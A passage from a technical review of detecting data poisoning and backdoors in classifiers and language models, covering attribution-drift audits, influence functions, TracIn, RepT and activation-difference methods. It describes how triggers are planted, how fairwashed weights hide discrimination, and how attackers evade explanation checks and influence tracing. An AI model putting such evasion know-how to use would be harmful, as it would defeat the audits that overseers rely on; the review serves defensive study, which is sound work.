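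The theorem also does not imply that a changed gradient proves tampering. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) uses nearly the same algebra to show how little a gradient can reveal. In its example, a hypothetical bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is always zero, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. The model discriminates exactly as before, but gender now looks negligible in its gradient.

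By the cosine formula, S between the two sets of weights is about 0.96, close to the maximum. An auditor looking for changes in behaviour would get a false alarm, because the two models agree on every applicant as long as the tax rule holds. A planted weight on v is dangerous because v becomes nonzero after deployment. The gradient shows that the weight exists, but the auditor needs other evidence to judge whether the feature will ever become active.

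### Poisoning the linear classifier

The linear classifier predicted from a message's text whether people would forward it often. The data were 30,066 messages posted between January and June 2026 by eleven Telegram channels that report on war. Shakhovska and colleagues kept the top and bottom thirds of messages by forwarding rate. They trained a logistic regression on 6,000 features, each measuring how prominent a sequence of three to five characters was in the message.

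The simulated attacker planted a rare string of text in some of the often-forwarded training messages. At deployment, the attacker appended the string to rarely forwarded messages, and the attack succeeded if the model classified them as often forwarded. Even without poisoning, the model made this mistake for 28% of them.

| Share poisoned | Accuracy | Coverage | Attribution drift S | Attack success |
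|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.733 | 0.899 | 0.098 | 28% |
| 15% | 0.752 | 0.894 | 0.105 | 66% |
| 35% | 0.785 | 0.896 | 0.120 | 77% |
| 60% | 0.823 | 0.893 | 0.150 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.177 | 88% |

A company watching accuracy and coverage would have thought the model was improving. Accuracy rose because the validation messages had the same poisoning as the training messages, and the planted string made them easier to classify. The theorem rules out the presence of this string in the validation data. The company could probably have found the string simply by counting character sequences and looking for any that were much more common in one class.

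A second version of the experiment is closer to the theorem. The researchers approved the model on clean January messages and did not recalibrate it afterwards. Attack success rose from 24% to 89%, while coverage on the approval data fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. This version matches the theorem only approximately, because training on poisoned messages can change the weights of ordinary features as well as the planted string.

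Shakhovska and colleagues describe attribution drift as the only quantity they measured that tracked the attack, with a correlation of 0.79 between S and attack success. But S never reached the study's alarm threshold of 0.20, so even the strongest attack would not have triggered the alarm. Accuracy correlated just as strongly with attack success, at 0.80 across the five rows of the table. Five data points are too few to show which signal is better, but a team that investigated unexplained gains in accuracy would have had just as much warning.

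The drift was also smallest where a warning would have been most useful. Poisoning 15% of the class produced about 63% of the total rise in attack success, but S rose only from 0.098 to 0.105, which was 9% of its total rise.

Lowering the limit would not solve this, because S also depends on how much data the model learned from. Clean models in the same study had these average drifts:

| Training messages | Attribution drift S, no poisoning |
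|---|---|
| 300 | 0.33 |
| 600 | 0.29 |
| 1,200 | 0.24 |
| 2,400 | 0.18 |
| 4,000 | 0.13 |

A clean model trained on 2,400 messages drifted as far as the most heavily poisoned model. A limit of 0.10 would catch all four attacks but also flag the average clean model at every size in this table. Routine compression can also cause a false alarm. When the researchers set the smallest 70% of a model's weights to zero, S rose to 0.26 while coverage stayed at 0.88.

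An auditor could do better by comparing only models trained on the same number of messages and setting the limit from clean retrainings. Strong attacks might then stand out. But the drift of clean models would have to vary by no more than a few thousandths to separate 0.105 from 0.098, and the published averages do not show how much it varied.

The individual features provide the best evidence for the check. The planted string's share of the total attribution grew as the poisoning increased, and pieces of the string eventually made up half of the twenty largest increases. An auditor with a trusted earlier model could notice in that list fragments of a string that never occurs in clean messages. This pattern is not visible in S, a single number that combines all 6,000 features.

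### Poisoning the language model

For the second test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, to do the same forwarding task. They trained a new output layer for the two classes and used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. The attacker planted a rare trigger phrase in some of the messages in one class, and the researchers approved the model using only clean messages.

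The backdoor was even more effective on the language model than on the linear model. Appending the phrase changed the classification in 39% of cases without poisoning, 99% when the attacker had poisoned 20% of the class, and 100% at higher shares. Coverage on clean messages stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, so the prediction test again missed the attack.

This time the explanation test missed the poisoning as well. The researchers computed integrated gradients for a fixed set of clean messages, using meaningless padding tokens as the baseline. They combined the scores into a profile with one entry for each token, or piece of text, in the model's vocabulary. Integrated gradients score only the tokens in a message, and none of the clean messages contained the trigger phrase, so its attribution was near zero "by construction", in the words of the study's methods section.

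The researchers saw no sign in the profile that the backdoor had changed the scores of ordinary words, but their test was not sensitive enough to rule this out. They trained only one model at each poisoning level, and the profiles varied a lot between runs. In the separate tests of training-set size, S was at least 0.20 at every size without any poisoning. The limit that did not flag the strongest attack on the linear model would therefore have flagged clean versions of Qwen.

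Shakhovska and colleagues present the language-model result as a boundary case and did not run the audit on messages containing the trigger. Including those messages could have made a large difference, as it did for the defences that inspect incoming inputs. In an example from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the word with the highest attribution changes from "brilliant" to "entirely" when "entirely", the trigger word, is inserted.

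A check on incoming messages can work without access to the model's internals. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, asked backdoored classifiers for a label and a short summary of the reason. They measured how much of the summary's wording came from the input and flagged summaries with unusually little overlap. They set the threshold using 256 clean examples, aiming for 5% false alarms. On Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same family, nearly every attack succeeded without the check, but at most 1.9% got past it on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, a set of news articles, between 1.2% and 50.3% got past it, depending on the type of trigger.

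This is consistent with the separation theorem, which concerns data from before deployment. But the check relies on attackers leaving the summaries alone. On the news dataset, Liu and Zou also trained the model to give well-grounded summaries for triggered inputs. With false alarms limited to 10%, 69 to 92% of attacks then got through, and a more resource-intensive follow-up check reduced this only to 46 to 63%. Liu and Zou consider explanations useful evidence, but not a guarantee.

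### Why the audits gave different results

The two experiments can't show how much of the failure was due to the language model's depth, because the explanation method changed too. For the linear classifier, the researchers took the profile from the model's coefficients, which exist whether or not a message contains the feature. For Qwen, they used integrated gradients on clean messages. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients on clean messages would have missed the planted string in the linear classifier too, as in the two-feature example.

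The proof gives a better reason to expect trouble with deep networks. It relies on a planted weight that is visible in the gradient at any clean input, but a deep network need not store a backdoor this way. If a gated term like the two-pixel trigger replaces W · v(x), the theorem's claims about predictions still hold, but the explanation test can't detect the backdoor from clean inputs.

The full proof averages gradients over reference inputs in which every feature is sometimes active. This averaging makes no difference for a linear model. For a gated backdoor, it would help only if the reference inputs included the combination of features that activates it, so the auditor would still have to search for the trigger.

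Together, the theorem and the experiments support a narrower claim than the study's title suggests. Someone limited to clean samples needs access to the model's internals to detect this kind of failure, but that access is not sufficient. The linear audit found the planted string because each feature had one weight and the researchers could read all of them. Qwen does not have a single weight for each word, because a word's effect depends on the words around it.

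*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how an attacker can build backdoors that remain undetectable even to a detector with a full description of the model. Srivastava gives a more favourable result for auditors who can probe a model's internal activity, and provides a formula for how many samples they need to estimate the model's risk. But those samples have to come from deployment, where the trigger occurs.

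## Tracing bad behaviour back to poisoned training data

Once a poisoned model has produced a bad output, an investigator can work backwards from it to the training data. If there is a trigger, the input that caused the output contains it, so the investigator no longer has to rely on clean inputs. A good training-data attribution method ranks the planted examples near the top for that output. The investigator can then delete them, retrain the model, and check whether the bad behaviour is gone.

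The best-known method, the influence function, approximates leave-one-out retraining. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), the method comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang first used it in machine learning in 2017.

### Deriving the influence function

Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss, or error, of a model with parameters θ on a training example z. Training on n examples looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss:

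J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

If one example z gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ). Every example starts with a weight of 1/n, so setting ε = −1/n removes z.

At a minimum, the slope is zero. If ∇ stands for the gradient, the slope with respect to every parameter, then the new best parameters θ_ε satisfy

∇J(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ_ε) = 0

Finding θ_ε exactly would require retraining. But if ε is small, θ_ε is close to θ*, and a first-order expansion around θ* gives

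∇J(θ*) + H (θ_ε − θ*) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ*) ≈ 0

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. It records how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. The first term is zero because θ* is a minimum, which leaves

θ_ε − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

Setting ε to −1/n gives the estimated change in the parameters when z is absent. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the estimated change in that loss:

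change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(z_test, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The last factor, ∇ℓ(z, θ*), is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the parameters. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a parameter change, which is small in directions where the loss curves steeply and large where it is nearly flat. The test gradient measures how much that change affects the output under investigation, and 1/n is the weight of one training example.

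To find poisoned training data, the investigator uses the input that produced the bad output as the test example. Removing a poisoned training example should lower the loss on that input if the investigator pairs it with the correct answer, and raise the loss if they pair it with the bad answer.

Suppose a model forecasts the same delivery time, θ days, for every parcel. Its training data are three real records of 1, 2 and 3 days and a planted record of 10 days. The loss on a record of y days is ½(θ − y)², so the best forecast is the average, 4 days. The gradient for each record is θ − y, and the curvature H is 1. A parcel whose forecast should have been 2 days gets 4, so its test gradient is 2.

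The gradient for the planted record is 4 − 10 = −6. Removing the record should therefore change the forecast by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5 days and the test loss by 2 × (−1.5) = −3. The table compares these estimates with the results of retraining.

| Record removed | Change in forecast, estimated | Change in forecast, actual | Change in test loss, estimated | Change in test loss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
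| 1 day | +0.75 | +1.00 | +1.50 | +2.50 |
| 2 days | +0.50 | +0.67 | +1.00 | +1.56 |
| 3 days | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.72 |
| 10 days (planted) | −1.50 | −2.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |

The estimated sizes are wrong because removing one record in four is a large change. With a thousand records, the estimated change in the forecast would be within 0.1% of the actual one. But even with four records the ranking is right, and an investigator looking for poison mainly needs the ranking. The planted record is the only one whose removal lowers the loss.

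### Three assumptions that deep networks break

The derivation assumes a convex loss, with upward curvature in every direction. A deep network's loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions, and inverting a curvature of zero means dividing by zero. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature. In a flat direction, inverting the damped curvature multiplies the gradient by 1/λ, so a λ of 0.001 gives that direction ten times as much weight as a λ of 0.01. The scores therefore depend partly on λ, a setting unrelated to the data. Without convexity, retraining with a different random seed can also change an output for reasons unrelated to the missing example.

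The derivation also assumes that training has converged, which is why ∇J(θ*) drops out. Developers often stop earlier to save computing time or avoid overfitting. Suppose training of the delivery model stopped when its forecast was 3.5 days. Removing the 3-day record and training to the end would raise the forecast by 0.83, to 4.33. Training to the end on all four records would have raised it by 0.5, to 4, so removing the record accounts for the other 0.33, but the formula gives only 0.125.

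The third assumption is that the change is small enough for the expansion to be accurate. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the largest curvature of the loss and the error of the expansion both grew as networks got deeper. Poisoning makes the assumption even less likely to hold because attackers usually plant many examples. Removing all 250 documents that backdoored a language model, for instance, is a much larger change than removing one.

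The Hessian is also too big to store or invert for large networks, so all the methods for these networks approximate it. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, which comes to about 650 trillion entries for ResNet-50, an image network with 25.5 million parameters.

### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Basu and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between influence scores and the effects of real retraining. They began with networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds upward curvature in every direction, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it considerably, and the estimated parameter changes were especially poor beyond five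 layers.

For each of several larger image networks, they then chose the test image with the highest loss and another with a median loss, took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores, and retrained the network without each of these in turn. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest network to the deepest. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

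| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The fall from 0.87 to 0.22 on MNIST made influence functions look unreliable for deep networks. Correlations were better on CIFAR-10, at about 0.6 or more for three of the five networks on the highest-loss image. Basu and colleagues suggest that the same networks have less spare capacity on CIFAR-10, which is a harder task than MNIST. Weight decay did not always help on CIFAR-10 either. For ResNet18, the correlation on the highest-loss image was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

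Each number in the table comes from one test image and 40 training images, so small differences mean little. With 40 points, even unrelated rankings often have a correlation of 0.15 or so. The correlation also varies with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 in a separate experiment on the small convolutional network. The decline with depth is large enough to be credible despite this variation, but the exact figure for any one network is unreliable.

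On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15 for both test images. Basu and colleagues questioned the retraining as well as the formula. When they trained the original network for two more passes through all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of this size can hide the effect of removing one image from 1.2 million, so the low correlations don't show how much of the error comes from the influence function rather than from noise in the retraining. They suggest measuring the effect of removing groups of images rather than single images.

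### What the formula estimates in a deep network

Bae and colleagues replied that the influence function is fairly accurate in deep networks, but as an estimate of something other than retraining. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a change around the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the trained ones.
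- Retraining continues a training process that had not converged.
- The first-order expansion replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The inverse Hessian is an approximation.

The first three accounted for most of the gap across their tasks, which included image classification and language modelling. The last two, which are true calculation errors, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

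They call the quantity that the formula does approximate the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For a model whose training stopped at parameters θˢ, it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(fᵢ(θ), fᵢ(θˢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² − (1/n) ℓ(z, θ)

Here fᵢ(θ) is the model's output on training example i. D is the Bregman divergence, the height of the loss at the new output above the tangent to the loss curve at the old output. It is zero when the outputs match and grows as they separate. The first term penalizes changes to the predictions, the second penalizes changes to the parameters, and the third rewards a higher loss on z. The PBRF is the result of making the trained model forget z while changing as little else as possible.

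For the delivery model's squared error, D is half the squared difference between the two outputs. With the forecast stopped at 3.5 days and no damping, making the model forget the 3-day record raises the forecast by 0.17. The influence function gave 0.125, much closer to this than to the 0.83 from retraining.

This is now the standard way to understand the formula. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for large language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as exact influence on the PBRF. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) introduces the PBRF after noting that the original form performs poorly in practice.

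Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can still be used to find influential or mislabelled examples. But an investigator who plans to delete examples and retrain needs to know what retraining would do, and the formula accurately approximates the result of a different procedure.

Another family of methods follows the training run, so it does not need convexity or convergence. TracIn, the best known, saves checkpoints during training, measures the similarity between the gradients of a training example and a test example at each checkpoint, and adds up the results. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a more exact method of this kind, which estimates the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. Existing versions assume a simple training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, but most modern models use AdamW. Adapting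 the method to AdamW raised the correlation between its estimates and the effects measured by retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 for a GPT-2 model at the highest learning rate tested.

The corrected scores were still poor in some settings. For a small Llama model, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest. In tests on MNIST, the scores were also less accurate for examples used early in training, because the errors had more steps to build up. Poisoned data used early in training may therefore be harder to trace.

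### Why a poisoned example can have almost no influence

Accurate influence scores are not enough to find poisoned training images. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, planted 20 images with a trigger in CIFAR-10 and computed an influence score for every training image, using the average loss on 20 test inputs. Only 2 of the 20 planted images were among the 190 with the highest scores. This is better than chance, which would put fewer than 0.1 there on average, but an investigator who deleted all 190 would have lost 188 clean images and left 18 poisoned ones.

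The researchers then tested whether better estimates would have helped. They trained 39 models, each with one training image left out. The images left out were all 20 poisoned images and those with the highest and lowest scores. Many poisoned images had real leave-one-out effects nearly as low as those of clean images, so even a perfect estimate of this effect would have missed them.

The cause is redundancy. If ten poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor and the attacker supplies 20, removing any one of them changes nothing. Each gets a score near zero, although together they are entirely responsible. In a version of the experiment with 50 poisoned images, Lin and colleagues could remove up to half of the training data at random without weakening the attack. The PBRF has the same problem in principle, since it also measures the effect of one example at a time.

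Their alternative is to train many models on random subsets of the data, some small enough for the attack to fail. A regression then estimates how much each training image contributes to the bad output across all the subsets. On the 20-image attack, 95.3% of the images this method flagged were poisoned, and it found 58.8% of the poisoned images. When they planted three attacks at once, it also matched bad outputs to the right attack with a precision of 96 to 97%. The drawback is the amount of training, which came to 739 models in an experiment on ImageNet data.

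### Poison that the model has already fitted

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found another reason why influence scores miss poisoned examples. The gradient of a training example shrinks as the model learns to fit it. A successful attack makes the model fit the poisoned examples very well, so their gradients are tiny by the end of training, which makes their influence scores tiny too. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a low-loss penalty.

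Suppose the gradient of the bad output is (1, 0). The gradient is (0.01, 0) for a poisoned example that the model has fitted and (3, 4) for an unusual clean example. TracIn multiplies matching entries and adds the products, which gives the poisoned example a score of 0.01 and the clean one a score of 3. Dividing each gradient by its length first leaves only its direction, and the scores become 1 and 0.6.

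Hammoudeh and Lowd call this correction renormalisation. To test it, they trained a network to separate frogs from a mixed class of aeroplanes and handwritten zeros, using 10,000 ordinary images and 150 zeros. The training zeros should have had the most influence on how the network classified a new zero, but existing methods consistently failed to rank them highly. Renormalisation improved every method, in one case by a factor of 25. Their best version, GAS, applies renormalisation at several checkpoints. In tests on images, speech and text, GAS often found all of the poisoned examples without flagging any clean ones.

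These results look much better than those of Lin and colleagues because GAS scores how similarly two examples would shift the model's parameters, rather than estimating the effect of removing one example. Twenty redundant poisoned images can all shift the parameters in the same direction as the bad output. A score can therefore detect poison well even if it poorly estimates the effect of retraining.

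### Disturbing the bad output

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one misclassified test image. The method blurs, rotates or recolours the image and pairs it with a random label, which breaks its link to the poison. It then compares each training image's influence score for the test image before and after the change. The scores of poisoned training images fall sharply, while those of most clean images change little or in no consistent direction. The method repeats this with several alterations and flags a training image if its score falls far enough in nearly all of them.

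The researchers tried three attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. One added a visible patch, one spread a faint pattern over the whole image, and one, called Witches' Brew, altered images slightly but left their labels correct. After deletion and retraining, Δ-Influence reduced the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases. EK-FAC, the influence-function approximation it builds on, did so in three.

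Most of the images it deleted were clean, as only 2.1% to 37.3% of the flagged images were poisoned. For the faint pattern on CIFAR-100, it found all 125 poisoned images but must have flagged about 4,300 of the 50,000 training images to do so. EK-FAC found nearly as many and flagged roughly 13,000. Retraining still works fairly well after such losses, but a company that wanted to identify the attacker would have to sort through thousands of clean images. Manual review may not add much, because participants in the dog-breed study who saw influential training examples failed to tell a bad classifier from a good one.

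The method found only 19.4% of the images poisoned by Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, yet deleting all the images it flagged stopped the attack. When the researchers instead deleted the 80.6% it missed, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that a few images did nearly all the damage. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because the flagged set also included about 2,800 clean images, while the missed set contained only poisoned ones. Deleting a few thousand random clean images along with the missed images would have been a fairer control.

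The starting point made a large difference. For the same attack, the researchers tried starting from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified test image. This worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it found only 8.4% of the poison and the attack remained fully effective. Starting from several misclassified images worked better than starting from one. For the patch attack on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five, and hardly changed with ten.

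### Tracing a language model's backdoor

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of test on language models. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 5,000 instructions, 5% of which carried the trigger "TY" and a response with altered sentiment. The trigger then worked more than 99% of the time. They used seven methods to rank the training examples, starting from triggered outputs. The table gives the share of poisoned examples among the top 100 for four of these methods. LESS compares gradient directions after adjusting for the training algorithm, and RepT is the paper's own method.

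| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| TracIn | 6.5% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| LESS | 8.5% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| RepT | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

A random ranking would score 5%, so the gradient methods were close to useless here. Li and colleagues say this is because the poisoned and clean examples were very similar, and because the size of a language model's gradient depends heavily on response length, with short responses getting larger gradients.

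For each example, RepT records the model's internal activity at one layer for the last token of the prompt, which summarises the input. It also records the gradient of the loss with respect to the activity at that layer for the first token of the response, which indicates how the activity should change to produce that response. It joins the two into one vector and ranks training examples by the cosine similarity of their vectors to that of the bad output. On a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, RepT took 0.43 hours, compared with 140 hours for LESS.

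Gradient methods did better when the poison had distinctive content. When the fine-tuning data contained harmful instructions, at least 90% of the top ten examples from LESS were harmful, but the share fell below 30% in the top 250. When the researchers planted a false claim about the chemical symbol for silver, 76 to 98% of the top ten examples from the plain influence function were false. RepT was nearly perfect on these tasks too.

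The backdoor test was easy for RepT in one respect, because every poisoned prompt contained the same unusual token, "TY", as the prompt under investigation. This helps any method that looks for similar prompts. A plain keyword search for "TY" might have worked just as well, but it was not among the six competing methods.

### Choosing what to trace

The same team set a harder test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), using a backdoor that needed both a trigger phrase and a particular context. The training data for Qwen3-8B contained 500 science questions with the trigger, that context and a wrong answer; 500 with the trigger, a harmless context and a correct answer; and 4,000 clean questions. A method that detects only the trigger would also flag the 500 harmless questions.

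A method that used only the similarity of internal activity had this problem. It flagged the harmless trigger examples about twice as often as random selection did. RepT also uses the gradient, so this result doesn't show how RepT would have done.

TracIn performed best, but only with the right measure of the bad behaviour. Most studies trace the loss on the whole response, but here the response was an explanation followed by an answer, and only the answer was wrong. The researchers scored each ranking of training examples by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for a random one. TracIn scored 0.48 when it traced the loss on the whole response and 0.87 when it traced the model's score for the wrong answer. Deleting the top 10% of examples in the second ranking and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, compared with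 the 5.0% that would have resulted from deleting exactly the poisoned examples.

Three other gradient methods scored no more than 0.22 on the same task, whichever measure they traced. The low-loss penalty may be one reason, since TracIn also uses checkpoints from before the model had fitted the poison. But LESS ignores the size of gradients and still did poorly, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. With the same settings, TracIn scored 0.86 on Gemma 2 but only 0.46 on Llama 3.1, where the backdoor was weaker and plain similarity of internal activity did better, at 0.63.

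Methods disagree partly because they define "influence" differently. Li and colleagues computed several definitions exactly on logistic regression, a convex model, to rule out approximation error. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking examples by the effect of one extra training step on each and ranking them by the effect predicted by the inverse Hessian gave a τ of only 0.04. An investigator therefore has to choose a definition even for a simple model, and that choice can matter more than the accuracy of the estimate.

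### Behaviour learned before fine-tuning

In all these language-model tests, the poison was in a few thousand fine-tuning examples. Poison in pretraining data is much harder to look for. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence functions on pretraining data, though with ordinary knowledge instead of poison. GPT-2-type models were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. If only the model trained on all the data had learned it, those sentences should have been the influential ones.

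On average, the methods found relevant sentences more often than not, but the results varied widely. For the largest model, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the target construction when it was "there are" with a quantifier, but at most 30% did when it was a reflexive pronoun such as "himself". A keyword search found the reflexives every time. For facts, the share was at most 35%. With K-FAC, the most consistent of the three approximations, most of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, such as Paris without France.

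A planted trigger might be easier to trace than a fact, because it is rare and nothing else in the data supports it. These experiments can't settle that, but they show that an influential training example may be related to a behaviour without being its source, which is a serious limitation when assigning blame.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, studied a case where the harmful data and the harmful behaviour look nothing alike. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The researchers collected such advice from two affected models and scored 12,000 code examples, half of them insecure, by how closely their gradients matched it. The AUC, the chance that an insecure example scored above a secure one, was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. The Qwen result is too close to chance level (0.5) to identify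 individual examples. The method can process about 940,000 examples an hour on eight high-end processors.

### The need for an observed bad output

Every successful trace so far began with a misclassified image, a triggered response or a collection of harmful advice. For the conditional backdoor, Li and colleagues got a best score of 0.87 when they started from the triggered question and its wrong answer. With other combinations of question and answer, no score exceeded 0.31 and most were near the random level of 0.1. Someone who has only clean inputs can't expect the rankings to identify the poison, because the planted examples have little effect on the outputs being explained.

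Hammoudeh and Lowd relax this requirement slightly with FIT, a system that doesn't require the user to know which output is bad. It searches a batch of test inputs for any whose prediction depends on an unusual number of highly influential training examples, since a small group of poisoned examples must have a strong effect to change a prediction. Finding one target was enough to disable an attack on almost all the others. But the batch must still contain a target, so for a backdoor, someone must already have submitted an input with the trigger. An input monitor like the one in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* could supply these inputs.

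*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) proposes a way to search for poisoned training data without starting from a bad output. The method averages each training example's influence over 1,000 clean documents and passes the examples with the highest scores to a second filter, on the assumption that poisoned examples will have unusually large scores. This could work for poison that damages a text summariser's ordinary output, but there is no reason to expect large scores if the poison plants a backdoor that doesn't affect the output on clean documents.

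Tracing also requires the training data, and TracIn needs checkpoints that few developers publish. As *ToxScreen* points out, an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples, and an auditor of a downloaded model may never have had access to the data.

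## Auditing a fine-tuned language model through its internal activity

An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and the original can look for a planted change without the training data or an example of bad behaviour. The auditor runs both models on the same text and compares their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. This comparison can show the effects of fine-tuning even on unrelated text, whereas the integrated gradients that missed the Qwen backdoor only scored the words in a message.

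### Subtracting the original model's activations

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe the simplest comparison. If h is the activation at token position j, the difference is

δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)

They compute this in the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, then average over the texts at each position. Suppose three texts give differences of (1.0, 0.4), (0.9, −0.5) and (1.1, 0.1). The average is (1.0, 0.0). The second number cancels out because it depended on the text. The first remains because fine-tuning produced a similar shift in all three texts.

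Two techniques make the average readable. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt where each word appears twice in a row, and records which words the model predicts next. Steering adds a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests. The multiple is the largest that keeps the answers coherent.

One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers. Applying Patchscope to its activations on random web text produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another had been trained on risky financial advice. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

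The study covered 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats. An agent built on GPT-5 received the Patchscope and steering results and guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning. Control agents could only chat with the two models and read unsteered answers to the prompts used for steering. Another language model graded the guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad topic.

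| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Reading the activations clearly helped. But all 33 models had a planted change, so these percentages don't measure how often an agent would find a sinister purpose in a harmless update. None of the planted changes was a backdoor with a trigger.

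### Narrow training and mixed training

The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its training error by making cake-related words more likely in any text.

To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's value. All three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. As a control, they made the same replacement along differences between random pairs of activations. This generally had little effect, but it was disruptive in the third model, Gemma 3 1B, so that model's result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

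They then mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 documents that taught a false fact. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the traces substantially. In Llama 3.2 1B the traces fell to baseline, although the model also learned the false facts less well. With equal amounts of false-fact and ordinary text, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. Narrow fine-tuning left such a clear trace that agents could still identify it when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the raw model, even though the differences between those two models also included the effects of all the chat training.

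The poisoned data in earlier sections was much more diluted than the planted documents in these mixtures. The RepT tests, for instance, had 19 clean examples for every poisoned one, while the mixing experiments used at most two ordinary documents for every planted one. A backdoor may also have no effect on random web text. The 91% success rate therefore comes from unusually easy targets.

### Learning one dictionary for both models

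An average difference combines everything that changed into one direction, whereas a crosscoder breaks the activations into thousands of features and identifies those that only one model uses. According to *SharedSAE* (2026), crosscoders are the standard tool for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

A crosscoder takes both models' activations for the same token and converts them into one list of feature strengths, f, nearly all of which are zero. It then rebuilds each model's activations from that list:

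h(original) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(original) + b(original)

h(fine-tuned) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(fine-tuned) + b(fine-tuned)

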